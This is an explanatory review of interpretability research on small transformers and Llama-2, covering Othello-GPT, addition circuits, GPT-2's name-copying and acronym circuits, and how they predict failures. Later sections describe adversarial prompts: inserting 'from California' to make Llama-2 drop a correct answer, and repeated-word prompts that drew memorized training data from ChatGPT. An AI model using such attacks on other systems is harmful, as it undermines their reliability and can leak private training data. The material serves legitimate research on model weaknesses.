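*When Generative Models Act as Simulators* (Brodjian, Hobley and Perona, 2026) contains the most careful test of impossible boards. The researchers flipped one disc after 20 moves, then searched exhaustively for a legal game ending on the resulting board. They found one for 441 boards and ruled it out for 555, and the search ran out of time on the other 4. They scored the edits on a scale from −1, where the predictions match the original board, to +1, where they match the edited one. Edits made with a linear probe scored +0.79 on the reachable boards and +0.84 on the unreachable ones. Their measure uses the probabilities and not only the ranking, and on standard Othello these edits removed about 70 percent of the error in the whole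 set of predictions. This is a good result, but further from perfect than the earlier error counts might suggest.

Brodjian and colleagues then trained the same kind of network on easier versions of the game. In one, trapped discs never change color, so every game fills the same checkerboard pattern and a disc's color depends only on its square. Probes read this board perfectly, even from an untrained network, but edits had practically no effect (around −0.95), because the network never needs to store the color separately from the square and an edit therefore has nothing to change.

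In another version, discs again keep their color, but a player may place a disc next to any disc of their own. The colors now affect which moves are legal, and a linear probe reads them well. Editing with that probe still failed, so an accurate probe doesn't guarantee control of the network. The failure can't be explained by the edited boards being impossible, although no game in this version can reach a board with a single flipped disc. When the researchers fitted a map from boards to activations for one particular point in the game, it succeeded on these same boards with a score of +0.86.

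Edits also work best in earlier layers than those where the board is easiest to read. Probes are most accurate in the later layers, at layer 6 in Baldwin's network, while Brodjian and colleagues found that edits worked best after layers 4 and 5 and failed from layer 6 onward. They cite *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu, 2023) for the same mismatch in late layers and in shallow networks. By that stage the network has already computed its moves from the board, so a change to the board comes too late.

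### An edited board is not an input

All of these results come from changing activations. No sequence of legal moves leads to an unreachable board, so the researchers could not have given the network one as a game. They fed in ordinary games and created the new state inside the network.

This test of how Othello-GPT gets from a board to its moves is hard to pass because the prediction covers every legal move. Someone who thinks the network only uses statistics about which moves tend to follow which others would have no reason to expect D6 on a board that no sequence of moves produces. The test also requires access to the activations.

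The result is much weaker evidence about how the network will treat unfamiliar games, because the edit skips the step in which the network works out the board from the moves. The edit also creates a contradiction, with the new board at the last move and the original game at all the earlier ones. This happens even when the new board is reachable, so the edited state is not quite what the network would compute from a real game that ended there. The results are strong evidence that the network uses its record of the board, but they are not successful predictions about a new input.

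An impossible board can also contain familiar patterns. Whether a move is legal depends only on the lines that run out from its square. On the impossible board above, D6 is legal because two white discs lie between it and a black disc, a pattern that surely occurs in many ordinary games. A network could pass the test by recognizing thousands of such patterns, without having learned anything like the general rule.

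### A board pieced together from local rules

Later research on individual neurons found evidence that Othello-GPT works largely in this way. If a player has just played A4, and B4 and C4 are occupied, one neuron in the second layer shifts the model towards representing B4, C4 and D4 as that player's. An earlier neuron suppresses this one when B4 is empty. The rule is often right because a disc on A4 often traps its neighbors, but it applies only to these squares and not to similar lines elsewhere on the board.

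The rule is also flawed because it checks that B4 and C4 are occupied, but not whose discs they are. If B4 already belongs to the player who moves at A4 and C4 belongs to the opponent, the move traps nothing on this line, but the neuron still fires and pushes the network's representation of C4 towards the wrong owner. The network then takes longer to settle on the right board, as other components correct the mistake in later layers. More generally, probe readings of a square often go up and down several times before they settle.

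The step from the board to the moves looks similar. There are 1,036 patterns of discs along a line that can make a move legal, and neurons in three of the later layers detect about 75 percent of them very accurately. Each of these neurons corresponds to one move. Deleting them lowered the probability of their moves in the middle layers, but only by 1.5 percent on average, so the prediction must depend on many components. *From States to Dynamics* (Cao, Hindupur and Ba, 2026) mentions another study that matched neurons with logical rules about the board and found those for trapping discs mainly in the later layers. The network could still contain a single compact algorithm, but nobody has found one, and the local rules seem to account for a lot of its behavior.

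The claim that the network keeps a board and uses it to pick moves is still true, but it summarizes what many separate local rules usually achieve together. On its own, it predicts that the network will always be right. The local rules predict that the network should go wrong in games where several rules misfire at once, or where one misfires too late for the remaining layers to correct it. Such a game would be a legal list of moves that anyone could type in, and we could use the rules to predict which square the network gets wrong and which illegal move follows. The researchers suggested that the network's rare errors might be cases of this kind, but they did not construct one.

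### Illegal moves as inputs

In a November 2026 study, Cao and colleagues did change the input, feeding Othello-GPT games that contained one illegal move. The model had never encountered illegal moves in training. They distinguished three kinds: playing on an occupied square, playing on an empty square without trapping any of the opponent's discs, and making a move that would be legal only for the other player.

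To isolate the effect of the illegal move, the experiment splits each game at one point into up to nine branches. One contains the move played, two contain other legal moves, and the rest contain illegal moves of different types. All other moves are the same across branches, so any difference in the activations must come from that single token. The extra legal moves serve as controls, because changing any move alters the activations somewhat. However, the shared later moves were chosen for the original board and may not fit any of the others.

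Linear probes trained on examples of legal and illegal moves told them apart with 89 percent accuracy. The researchers also tried a detector that needs no examples of illegal moves. It measures how far the activation vector z travels from one move to the next,

d_t = ‖z_t − z_(t−1)‖

and compares these distances over the four moves before and after each point with what is normal at that stage of a legal game. Steps tend to be shorter than usual after a violation. Given one random illegal move and one random legal one, the detector gave the illegal move the higher score 68 percent of the time, where guessing would give 50 percent. It did best on moves that trap nothing (76 percent) and worst on moves to occupied squares (60 percent). Measuring the distance between the features of a sparse autoencoder raised the overall figure to about 75 percent. At the best threshold, however, the original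 detector still flagged 37 percent of the legal controls.

So the network's activations do respond differently to illegal moves, but Cao and colleagues did not predict which moves the network would choose next. They could have used a probe to read the board after the illegal move, listed the legal moves on that board, and checked whether the network predicted them. This would be Li and colleagues' test with an actual input instead of the edit.

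They came closer to this in a smaller experiment with legal moves. They found 1,000 positions where a move traps exactly one disc, and paired each with another legal move that stays off every line through that disc. Under the rules, only the first move flips the disc, and the probe's readings matched this. The probe's odds on who owned the disc typically differed by a factor of about a million between the two moves. This experiment tests the first half of the process, from moves to board, by changing the input and using a proper control, although the outcome is again a probe reading and not a move.

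Cao and colleagues tested the network from the outside by having it write 1,000 complete games, and 885 contained no illegal move. They also describe a more pointed test by Keyon Vafa and others, who studied the version of Othello-GPT trained on championship games between people. Different orders of moves can lead to the same board, so a network that relies on the board should predict the same next moves after each of them. This version did not, and when the researchers replaced even a small share of its moves with other legal ones, most of its games became invalid. The version trained on random games did not have this problem. The difference was partly foreseeable, because Li and colleagues could read the board from the championship version with an error rate of 9.4 percent at best, compared with 1.7 percent for the random-game version. But the error rate can't be used to identify which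 games would make the network fail, and Vafa and others found such games without looking inside it.

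## Predicted failures in addition, name-copying and acronym circuits

The local rules in Othello-GPT imply that certain legal games should lead it to an illegal move, but its researchers did not construct such a game. For simpler tasks, others have used a model's mechanism to find inputs on which it should fail. In *Understanding Addition In Transformers*, Quirke and Barez (2023) worked out how a small transformer adds two numbers and concluded that it could not carry a one across several columns. As they expected, it did badly on sums such as 445 + 555.

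### Why long carries should fail

The network has a single layer with three attention heads, and it reads a sum as text, one digit per token. It has to write the leftmost digit of the answer first, before it has written any of the columns that might carry into that digit. People usually avoid this problem by adding from the right, so that each carry is ready when they need it.

For each answer digit, the three heads read the digit's own column and the two columns to its right. The digit's own column gives the "base add", the sum of the two digits without any carry. The next column shows whether there is a carry ("make carry 1") or a sum of exactly nine ("make sum 9"), which would pass on a carry from further right. The last column shows only whether there is a carry. A block of ordinary neurons then combines the three results into a digit. Quirke and Barez found support for this division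 of labor by removing individual heads. On sums without carries, removing the head for the base add raised the loss (a measure of how little probability the network gives the correct digit) from 0.05 to 3.7, while removing either of the others raised it only to 0.08. They did not test how the neurons combine the results.

Their pseudocode comes down to two lines. Write s_k for the sum of the two digits in column k, with the units as column 0. The answer digit A_k is then

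A_k = (s_k + c_k) mod 10

c_k = 1 if s_(k−1) ≥ 10, or if s_(k−1) = 9 and s_(k−2) ≥ 10; otherwise c_k = 0

The rule never looks more than two columns to the right. For 445 + 555, it gives the following digits.

| Column | Sum of the digits | Carry under the rule | Digit under the rule | Correct digit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Units | 5 + 5 = 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Tens | 4 + 5 = 9 | 1, because the units reach 10 | 0 | 0 |
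| Hundreds | 4 + 5 = 9 | 1, because the tens make 9 and the units reach 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Thousands | 0 + 0 = 0 | 0, because the hundreds and the tens both make only 9 | 0 | 1 |

The carry from the units has to pass through two columns that each sum to nine to reach the thousands, which is one more column than the network can handle. The network should therefore answer 0 instead of 1000. It should get 45 + 55 right, because there the carry passes through only one such column.

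In training, the loss was low for sums like 45 + 55 and high for long cascades like 445 + 555. Quirke and Barez show this with graphs, which are very noisy for sums with nines, and give no number for cascades alone. One of their tables lists a final loss below 0.001 for all sums with nines together, but they say that table's values are not very informative. A second network, trained from a different random start and with a different answer format, had the same weakness.

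A later study supplies a better number. Quirke, Neo and Barez (2024), in *Understanding Addition and Subtraction in Transformers*, tested a one-layer network of the same kind on a million five-digit sums, and it got 12,621 of them wrong, or 1.26 percent. The pseudocode allows a rough check of this figure. Two random digits add up to ten or more with probability 0.45 and to exactly nine with probability 0.1. The rule fails when a column with a carry has two nines directly to its left, and in a five-digit sum this pattern can start in three places, so the expected share of failures is

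3 × 0.45 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.0135

The prediction of 1.35 percent is very close if the test sums were random. It depends on the rule holding for every digit, although Quirke and Barez did not fully work out how the network computes the first two.

The exact wrong answers are less certain. Quirke and colleagues say that the older network uses only the base add and a simple carry from the next column, and that it answers 555 + 446 with 0901. The pseudocode gives 0001 for this sum. A network that used only the next column to work out the carry would give 0901, but it would also fail on 45 + 55 and get about 17 percent of random sums wrong. The error rate therefore fits the pseudocode better, but the 0901 example conflicts with it. A list of the network's actual answers to a few hundred cascades would show which description is right.

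Even without looking inside the network, someone could have guessed that long carries would be hard, since sums like 999 + 1 are an obvious test for a program that writes its answer from left to right. Quirke and Barez also knew that these cascades were rare and added extra ones to the training data. Knowing the mechanism makes it possible to predict more precisely that the network can handle a carry through one nine but not through two.

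### A network that keeps the question open

Quirke and colleagues tried to remove the weakness. Adding more cascades to the training data of a one-layer network sped up training but did not lower the loss. Giving the network four or five heads did not help either, although an extra head could in principle have read one more column. In the 2023 study, a network with four heads seemed to split a single task between two of them. The smallest networks that improved much had two layers, each with three heads.

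These networks use three values for each column instead of two. A column definitely produces a carry (1), definitely does not (0), or is uncertain (U) because its digits add up to nine. To combine a column with the one to its right, the network keeps the left value if it is 0 or 1, and otherwise takes the right one. In 445 + 555, the hundreds and the tens are both U and the units are 1:

U, U, 1 → U, 1 → 1

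The thousands column therefore receives its carry. Because the units column has nothing to its right, it is never uncertain, and so every chain ends in a definite answer. The networks do most of this while they are still reading the question. (Networks trained on modular addition, where sums wrap around as on a clock, use rotations around a circle instead.)

Of the 15 two-layer networks trained only on addition, 13 made fewer than ten mistakes in a million sums, and several made none. Those 13 handled between 5 and 13 digits, and the other two, which handled 14 and 15 digits, made 199 and 10 mistakes respectively. Quirke and colleagues changed single carries inside four networks, two of which can also subtract. Switching the carry that decides a digit changed only that digit, and similar changes expected to have no effect had none.

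They do not claim that large language models add in this way, and they cite a study of Claude 3.5 Haiku that found it adds using a mixture of lookup tables and rough estimates. Their networks also learned only arithmetic, so it was clear from the start which inputs would be difficult, whereas this is less clear with ordinary sentences.

### How GPT-2 small picks a name

Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, studied indirect object identification in GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads. In this task, the model should continue "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". They proposed that the model finds the names, discards any name that occurs twice, and outputs the one that is left. Three main types of head carry out these steps.

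- Duplicate-token heads act at the second "John". They attend back to the first "John" and record that the name is a repeat and where it stood before.
- S-inhibition heads (S for "subject") act at the last word. They read the record from the second "John" and change what the next group looks for, so that it attends less to "John".
- Name-mover heads also act at the last word. They attend to the name that remains and copy it to the output.

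The full circuit has 26 heads of seven types. Some of the others detect the repetition by a second route, and some lower the score of the name they attend to, which works against the name-movers. The researchers traced the circuit backwards from the output by patching in activations from sentences with three unrelated names and seeing which connections mattered. Ablation alone would have misled them, because when they removed the name-mover heads, a group of backup heads took over and performance fell by only 5 percent.

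If the model gives names lower scores because they are repeated, repeating the correct name should cause errors. Wang and colleagues tested this by adding a short sentence such as "Mary had a good day" before "John gave". As a control, they used the same sentences with John's name in place of Mary's. They counted an error whenever the model scored John above Mary, and also measured the logit difference, the gap between the two names' scores before the model converts them to probabilities.

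| Prompt | Logit difference | Probability of "Mary" | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.55 | 0.49 | 0.7% |
| Extra sentence about John | 3.64 | 0.59 | 0.4% |
| Extra sentence about Mary | 1.23 | 0.36 | 23.4% |

The control rules out the possibility that any extra sentence would have disturbed the model. An extra "Mary" made the model less likely to output "Mary", while an extra "John" slightly reduced the errors. The circuit predicts the harmful effect of the extra "Mary", even though a natural guess is that mentioning a name more often makes a language model more likely to output it.

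Wang and colleagues say the sentences are simple enough that someone could have found them without knowing the circuit, given enough effort. They also found that the S-inhibition heads attend to the second "Mary" in these sentences, a behavior their analysis had not covered. The three-step rule does not predict how often the model will fail. Taken literally, it discards both names and leaves nothing to output, yet the model still preferred the right name more than three quarters of the time.

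### The rule and the circuit disagree

The explanation exists both as the three-step rule in words and as the circuit itself, which researchers can run alone by freezing the rest of the model at its average activations. In *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024) ran the full model and the circuit on sentences like the distractors and found that the two forms of the explanation gave opposite predictions.

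| Times "Mary" appears | Full model | Published circuit | Circuit with added connections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Once | 3.48 | 3.12 | – |
| Twice | 2.12 | 2.72 | 1.62 |
| Three times | 1.23 | 3.17 | 0.97 |

The numbers are logit differences, so higher is better. Each extra "Mary" lowers the full model's logit difference but not the published circuit's. Anyone using the circuit to predict the distractors' effect would have expected little harm.

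This happens because researchers isolated the published circuit using sentences in which only John's name occurs twice. In those sentences, only the second "John" affects the duplicate-token heads, so the circuit keeps only that connection. When "Mary" is also repeated, the frozen parts of the model stop the second "Mary" from affecting these heads. The circuit can then suppress only John, which is always correct. Nainani and colleagues call this "S2 hacking", after the label for the second mention of the subject.

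Restoring the connections from the extra mentions of Mary made the circuit's performance fall along with the model's. This took no new heads, only 10 new connections for two mentions and 20 for three, on top of the original 110. So Wang and colleagues' description of what the heads do roughly holds for any repeated name, but their list of connections was right only for the kind of sentence used to find it.

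The added connections also help explain why the model often still succeeds. When "Mary" appears twice, the logit difference is 2.12, which means odds of about eight to one for the right name. Two of the S-inhibition heads still attend mainly to the second "John". The model also does better when Mary comes first, and one early head attends far more to the word after whichever name came first. A distractor that exploits this would introduce John first.

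### Searching for acronyms that fail

Another way to find failures is to search for them first and then look for the mechanism. García-Carrasco, Maté and Trujillo (2024), in *How does GPT-2 Predict Acronyms?*, had already found a circuit of eight heads that GPT-2 small uses to complete acronyms, for example by predicting "O" after "The Chief Executive Officer (CE". The most important heads, called letter-mover heads, attend to the word whose initial comes next and copy its first letter. This description gives no reason to expect some letters to be harder to predict than others.

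In *Detecting and Understanding Vulnerabilities in Language Models via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), the same researchers started with phrases that the model completed correctly and used gradient descent to change the third word. Gradient descent cannot work directly on words, so at each step they adjusted the word's vector and switched to the nearest real noun.

Among 1,000 phrases that the model got wrong, third words starting with A were about six times as common as in the original dataset, and those starting with S were about three times as common.

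The researchers then measured how much each head raised or lowered the score of the correct letter. Head 10.10 (the eleventh head in the eleventh layer, since both counts start at zero) lowered it the most, but it is also one of the most important heads for completing acronyms correctly. On the failed phrases with A or S, this head pushed the model towards Q.

Knowing the circuit helped the researchers decide where to look, but it played no part in choosing the words. The program used the gradients of the whole model and would have found the same phrases if nobody had known about the circuit. The researchers formed a hypothesis about head 10.10 but did not test it on new inputs. They could have picked new nouns starting with A, predicted that the model would answer Q, and used nouns with other initials as controls. It would also help to know why only some words with A fail, which the tendency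 towards Q alone doesn't explain.

### Inputs where the circuit and the model part ways

All the predictions about names rely on a circuit that matches the model well on average. In *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation*, uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso (2024) looked for the inputs on which the name-copying circuit and two others match their models worst. The docstring circuit, in a small transformer, completes the documentation of Python functions by naming the next parameter. The greater-than circuit, also in GPT-2 small, completes phrases like "The war lasted from the year 1741 to 17" with a later year.

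To compare a circuit with its model, they used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

D(M ‖ C) = Σ_y M(y) · log(M(y) / C(y))

where M(y) is the probability that the full model gives to the next token y, and C(y) is the probability from the circuit. The divergence is zero if the two agree on every token. If the model were certain of one token, a divergence of 5 (with natural logarithms) would mean that the circuit gave that token a probability below 1 percent.

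To run a circuit alone, they replaced the activations of everything outside it with activations from another prompt of the same task. They paired each of 1,000 prompts with each of 1,000 replacement prompts, which made a million pairs for each circuit.

| Circuit | Mean divergence | 99th percentile | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name-copying | 5.15 | 9.25 | 14.64 |
| Docstring | 3.91 | 8.03 | 12.07 |
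| Greater-than | 2.09 | 4.23 | 5.31 |

All of these prompts came from the same templates that researchers had used to study the circuits. For name-copying, the worst cases often involved a romantic object, such as a kiss or a necklace. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso suggest that parts of the model outside the circuit become active in romantic contexts. Their dataset contained only eight objects, so other objects may well have a similar effect.

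In the docstring task, seven of the ten worst pairs shared one replacement prompt, whose function had a parameter called "file". The circuit then tended to answer "file", although that word was not in the prompt it was supposed to complete. The greater-than circuit did much better, giving the same top answer as the model even in its ten worst cases. The researchers explained that these cases were the worst because a late starting year such as 94 leaves few valid answers, while a replacement prompt with the year 01 allows almost any.

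This test is stricter than the one the name-copying circuit was designed to pass. Wang and colleagues compared the scores of two names, and their circuit kept 87 percent of the model's average logit difference. The KL divergence covers the whole vocabulary, so it can be large even when the circuit and the full model both prefer "Mary". The replacement prompts also differed in objects and places, whereas in the original dataset they differed only in the names. Some of the divergence, like the stray "file", comes from information in the replacement prompts.

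Even so, the results limit what the circuits can predict. Repeating the recipient's name raised errors across a large set of sentences, and that finding doesn't depend on the circuit being complete. Predicting which of those sentences will fail would require knowing everything else that affects the model's choice, and the results with romantic objects suggest that the circuit leaves some of it out.

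### Whether a circuit reproduces the model's mistakes

*Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, September 2026) tested the published name-copying circuit on the ordinary prompts that GPT-2 small gets wrong, 884 out of 100,000. With the rest of the model's activations fixed at their averages, the circuit agreed with the model on 99.5 percent of the prompts the model got right, but on only 15.2 percent of those it got wrong. On most of these errors, the circuit gave the correct name. Circuits found by automatic methods reproduced between 11 and 42 percent of the errors.

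In name-copying, the circuits reproduced fewer of the model's errors than of its correct answers, even when Zhang and colleagues compared the errors with correct answers that were equally close calls. The difference could otherwise have arisen because the model's errors tend to be close calls, which any small disturbance could reverse. The same comparison did narrow the difference for some other tasks.

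They then searched for heads to put back. Adding 63 combinations of head and position raised the share of errors the circuit reproduced on new prompts from 14.2 to 75.1 percent, while agreement on correct answers fell by less than half a percentage point. Random additions of the same kind reproduced at most 41 percent of the errors, and biasing the circuit towards the wrong name reproduced 20 percent.

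The original circuit had left out information about the object, among other things. The restored heads send the S-inhibition heads information about the object being given, and the S-inhibition heads can then fail to suppress the wrong name. In 137 newly reproduced errors, Zhang and colleagues replaced this information with what the S-inhibition heads would have received if the object had been a snack. The circuit then gave the right name in 107 cases. This supports the suspicion that objects matter, but it doesn't show which property of an object causes the error, or that romance is involved.

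The replacement changed activations but not the prompt. The corresponding test on an input would be to write "snack" in the sentence and predict which of GPT-2 small's mistakes disappear. Such an input could not be derived from the three-step rule, because the rule depends only on the names.

*Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports far more failures than these. GPT-2 small completes only 79.7 percent of its name-copying prompts correctly, compared with 99.3 percent in the original study. The difference probably comes from the scoring. Wang and colleagues checked only whether the model ranked the right name above the wrong one, and it often ranks some other word above both. Researchers cannot predict those failures from a circuit for choosing between two names.

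### Different wording, different circuit

Nainani and colleagues found that the model used the same heads after they added sentences to the prompt, but two studies suggest that even a small change of wording can change which circuit a model uses. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026) traces a separate circuit for each prompt. In GPT-2 small, the name-copying circuits fall into two clear groups, depending on which of the two names comes first. In Pythia-160M, another small model, they group by the wording of the sentence. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) also finds that both models use different circuits for different templates in name-copying, greater-than and subject-verb agreement. For agreement in GPT-2 small, the circuits for two groups of templates barely overlap.

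These findings do not necessarily conflict with the reuse of heads. Nainani and colleagues looked for heads that matter on average over many prompts, and an average can include heads that matter for only some of them. The methods also differ in how small an effect they count. But a distractor designed from an averaged circuit may work well in one template and poorly in another, and the overall error rate of 23.4 percent does not show whether this happened. *Certified Circuits* (2026) tests circuits under a change of wording by deriving them from the usual name-copying and greater-than prompts and then evaluating them on prompts with added distractors.

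## Two attention mechanisms in Llama-2 and the prompts that expose them

GPT-2 small, the model with the name-copying and acronym circuits, has about 124 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). Llama-2, a family of language models that Meta released in 2023, starts at 7 billion. Two groups of researchers studied attention in Llama-2 and used what they learned to design new prompts. One group added "from California" to a prompt that the model had correctly answered with "California", and the model stopped giving that answer. The other predicted that two different words could have the same effect inside the model as one word repeated a thousand times.

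### Forbidding the right answer

In *Forbidden Facts*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2023) studied how the chat version of Llama-2 obeys an instruction not to say a certain word. They told the model to answer truthfully with a single word, forbade one word, and then gave the beginning of a fact, such as "The Golden Gate Bridge is in the state of". The model can answer "California" if the forbidden word is "Florida" or "floor", but if the forbidden word is "California", the instruction to answer truthfully conflicts with the instruction to avoid that word.

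Forbidding the right answer lowered its odds by a factor of more than 1,000 on average, compared with forbidding a wrong one. The researchers excluded facts where the odds fell by less than a factor of 100 from this average.

To find out which parts of the model cause the drop, they used the fact that the residual stream is a sum. In the 7-billion-parameter model, the final vector at the last token has 1,057 terms: the starting vector, the outputs of 1,024 attention heads, and the outputs of 32 blocks of ordinary neurons. The researchers patched one term at a time from a run that forbids the right answer into a run that forbids a wrong one. The importance of term i is the average of

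ℓ(r′_i + Σ_(j≠i) r_j) − ℓ(Σ_j r_j), where ℓ(x) = log(p(x) / (1 − p(x)))

Here r_j is a term from the run that forbids a wrong answer, r′_i is the replacement, and p(x) is the probability of the right answer when the final vector is x. The more negative the result, the more the term suppresses the right answer. This measures only direct effects, so it understates the role of an early head that works by passing information to a later one.

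Inserting the top 35 terms together suppressed the right answer as strongly as inserting all 1,057. Those 35 terms were 28 attention heads and 7 blocks of neurons. The number hardly changes with model size. It was 36 for the 13-billion-parameter version and 34 for the 70-billion-parameter version.

### Heads that push down what they attend to

At the last token, the ten most important heads put an average of 19.6 percent of their attention on the forbidden word, compared with 0.9 percent for the other heads. To test what each head does with a word it attends to, Wang and colleagues then fed the vector for a single word through the weights the head uses for copying and looked at the effect on the scores of all possible answers. The ten heads tended to lower that word's score more than the scores of other words.

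A suppressor head of this kind therefore makes the model less likely to output whatever token it attends to. The name-copying circuit in GPT-2 small also contains heads that do this to names, and *Copying Before Suppression* (2026) describes similar heads in models with up to a billion parameters.

This account also predicts which wrong answer the model will give. If the heads remove the right answer and its close variants, the model should give the next answer on its list. For example, if its top four answers are "Football", "Futbol", "FOOT" and "Tennis", forbidding "Football" should produce "Tennis". The researchers report that this rule is reliable on their dataset.

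Pushing down a word does not involve checking that the word is really forbidden. If another word attracts a suppressor head, the head should push that word down too. (Heads that count the characters in a line can also go wrong when other text attracts their attention.)

However, the 28 heads vary widely. The top one puts 57.1 percent of its attention on the forbidden word, while another important head puts only 0.04 percent there and suppresses words weakly. A head outside the group of 35 attends to the forbidden word more than this weak head does and suppresses words more strongly. The top heads also attend more to the forbidden word when it is the right answer, so they must be using more than the instruction.

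An attention head scores each token it could read from by comparing a query vector, calculated at the current position, with a key vector, calculated at that token's position. The top head attends fully to the forbidden word only when both vectors include information from earlier layers. The researchers could not work out the rest of the calculation, and they acknowledge that they did not fully explain what determines where even one suppressor head attends.

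### Adding "from California"

They did find words that the heads attend to even when those words aren't forbidden. One head, L27H29 (head 29 in layer 27, counting from zero), attends strongly to "California" even when another word is forbidden. So they took the question about the Golden Gate Bridge, made "floor" the forbidden word, and described the model in the prompt's first sentence as an assistant "from California". The probability of the correct answer fell from 96.3 to 17.7 percent, and the top answer became "San Francisco".

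As with the extra "Mary" in the name-copying task, someone who didn't know about these heads might well have predicted the opposite.

To check that the suppressor heads were responsible, the researchers reran the altered prompt with some components restored to their values from the original prompt.

| Prompt and restored components | Probability of "California" |
|---|---|
| Original prompt | 96.3% |
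| With "from California" | 17.7% |
| Top suppressor head restored | 37.3% |
| Top three suppressor heads restored | 59.9% |
| Top three heads and top four blocks of neurons restored | 94.3% |

For this prompt, the three heads account for about half of the lost probability. Most of the rest returned only when the researchers also restored four blocks of neurons, whose workings they had not studied.

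The same two words also worked on the 13-billion-parameter model, which had given "California" a probability of 93.9 percent. Its top answer became "Sure thing!" rather than another place name, so the rule about the next answer on the list does not seem to hold for this model. Another successful prompt described the model as an assistant "to Trump" and asked for the 45th president of the United States.

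Wang and colleagues found no such prompt for the largest model, which has 70 billion parameters. Larger models might suppress words in a cleaner way that is harder to exploit. But the researchers found the original attack by studying the smallest model's attention heads in detail, and they did not repeat this for the largest model because it was much harder to work with. They only tried variations of prompts that had worked before, so their failure is weak evidence that the largest model is immune.

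### How much understanding the attack needed

The researchers describe the model's mechanisms as closer to "messy heuristics" than to simple algorithms, and suggest that some of the main goals of interpretability may be out of reach. But the attack is also a success for interpretability, because they used a partial explanation to find a prompt that changes the answer in a surprising direction.

To design the attack, the researchers needed to know which heads suppress the words they attend to and which words attract those heads, but not how the heads calculate their attention. They later explained that they found these words by searching all of the model's embeddings (the tokens' starting vectors) for the ones that attracted the heads most. The attack worked even though an earlier version of the paper said that the heads favor correct answers over all other words, a mistake the researchers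 later acknowledged.

The search ranked words by the attention they attracted, and the researchers still had to predict that more attention to "California" would make the model less likely to output it. The attack was therefore not trial and error on outputs, unlike the acronym study, where a program changed words until the answer was wrong.

The comparisons are weaker, because the researchers don't report two useful controls. One is to write "from Texas" in the same place, which should leave "California" mostly unaffected if the explanation is right. The other is to add "from California" to a prompt with no forbidden word. They also give no success rate over the 2,634 facts in their dataset. They have said that the attack works only in some cases, and one of them doubted that a full set of rules for when it works would fit into 100 pages. They also said that another installation of the same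 model answered "Bay" instead of "San Francisco".

A behavioral search might also have found the weakness. For every fact in the dataset, someone could insert the correct answer into the description of the assistant and count how often the model then gets it wrong. This would take only a few thousand runs, but someone would first have to think of putting the answer there. The researchers had a reason to try it because they had analyzed the heads.

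### Forbidden words in newer models

Llama-2 is now several generations old, and some newer models are fairly good at avoiding forbidden words. In *Don't Say It!*, Candussio, Padovani and colleagues (2026) had models play Taboo, in which players describe a word without using certain related words. OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b followed the rules on 97.4 percent of 194 Italian cards when it could reason before answering, but on only 72.2 percent when it could not. Google's small Gemma-3-4b followed them on 91.2 percent without reasoning. When the researchers left the forbidden words out of the prompt and instead steered Gemma's activations away from features for those words, it complied on only 55.7 percent.

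Rana (2026), in *Semantic Gravity Wells*, studied a task closer to the one in *Forbidden Facts*, using Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a model from 2024. Across 2,500 questions with one-word answers, the chance that the model says the forbidden word is roughly

σ(−2.95 + 2.76 · P_0)

where P_0 is the probability that it would have given this word without the ban, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Violations rose from 5 percent of answers when P_0 was below 0.2 to 44 percent when it was at least 0.8. Individual questions vary widely around this curve, but it forecasts the average failure rate from the model's output probabilities alone. Nobody needs to know how the suppression works to use it.

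Rana found that attention in the last layers lowers the forbidden word's score, while the blocks of neurons raise it. For the answers with the highest P_0, when the model obeyed, attention in the last layer lowered the score by 1.2 and the neurons raised it by 9.7. When the model failed, attention lowered the score by 0.8 and the neurons raised it by 12.4. The amount of attention on the forbidden word was almost the same in both cases, so it cannot be used to predict which answers will break the rule.

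That result uses an average over all heads, which could hide a few specialized ones. In *The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models*, Ramnauth and Scassellati (2026) found that heads in Llama-3.1-8B attended slightly less, on average, to a forbidden concept than to one the prompt simply mentioned, but some heads in the middle layers attended more to the forbidden one. Probes could still read the concept from the activations when the model avoided saying it. These studies suggest that newer models still have internal mechanisms for suppressing words, but none included a search for words that trigger these mechanisms by mistake.

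### Why the first token attracts attention

The second case is a known failure of ChatGPT and several other older language models. When users asked them to repeat one word many times, the models eventually drifted into unrelated text, which sometimes included passages memorized from the training data. *Interpreting the Repeated Token Phenomenon in Large Language Models* (Yona, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) traced this failure to attention sinks.

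A head's attention weights must add up to one even when no earlier token is relevant. In many language models, the heads then put much of the weight on the first token, which is called an attention sink. This usually does little harm because the heads copy very little from that token. Heads copy information as value vectors, and *Attention Needs to Focus* (Fu, Song and colleagues, 2026) measured the length of these vectors in a newer model, Qwen3-4B. The length was 0.46 for the first token of a sentence and between 2.6 and 4.8 for the others.

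In Llama-2, Yona and colleagues found that the sink forms in three steps.

1. The first attention layer marks the first token. Because of a restriction called causal masking, a token can attend only to itself and to earlier tokens. In this layer, a token's query and its own key are almost at right angles, so the heads prefer to attend to other tokens. The first token has no others to attend to, so it has to put all its attention on itself, and this gives it a distinctive output.
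2. In the next layer, a couple of neurons respond to this output by adding a very large vector to the residual stream at that position.
3. Heads in later layers attend strongly to the position with the large vector.

Switching off the neurons from the second step shrank the unusually large vectors for both the first token and words repeated many times, so the same neurons are responsible in both cases.

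### Why a repeated word looks like a first token

The first layer identifies a token that can attend only to itself, which normally means the first one. But a long series of identical tokens produces nearly the same output. Suppose a text has k ordinary tokens followed by n copies of one word, and each copy has the value vector v. At the last copy, a head's output before its final weights is

Σ_(j≤k) α_j v_j + (1 − Σ_(j≤k) α_j) · v

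where α_j is the attention to the j-th ordinary token. If the word stood alone, the output would be exactly v. As the number of copies grows, they take up more and more of the attention, and the difference between the two outputs is at most

2 · r · k · e^δ / n

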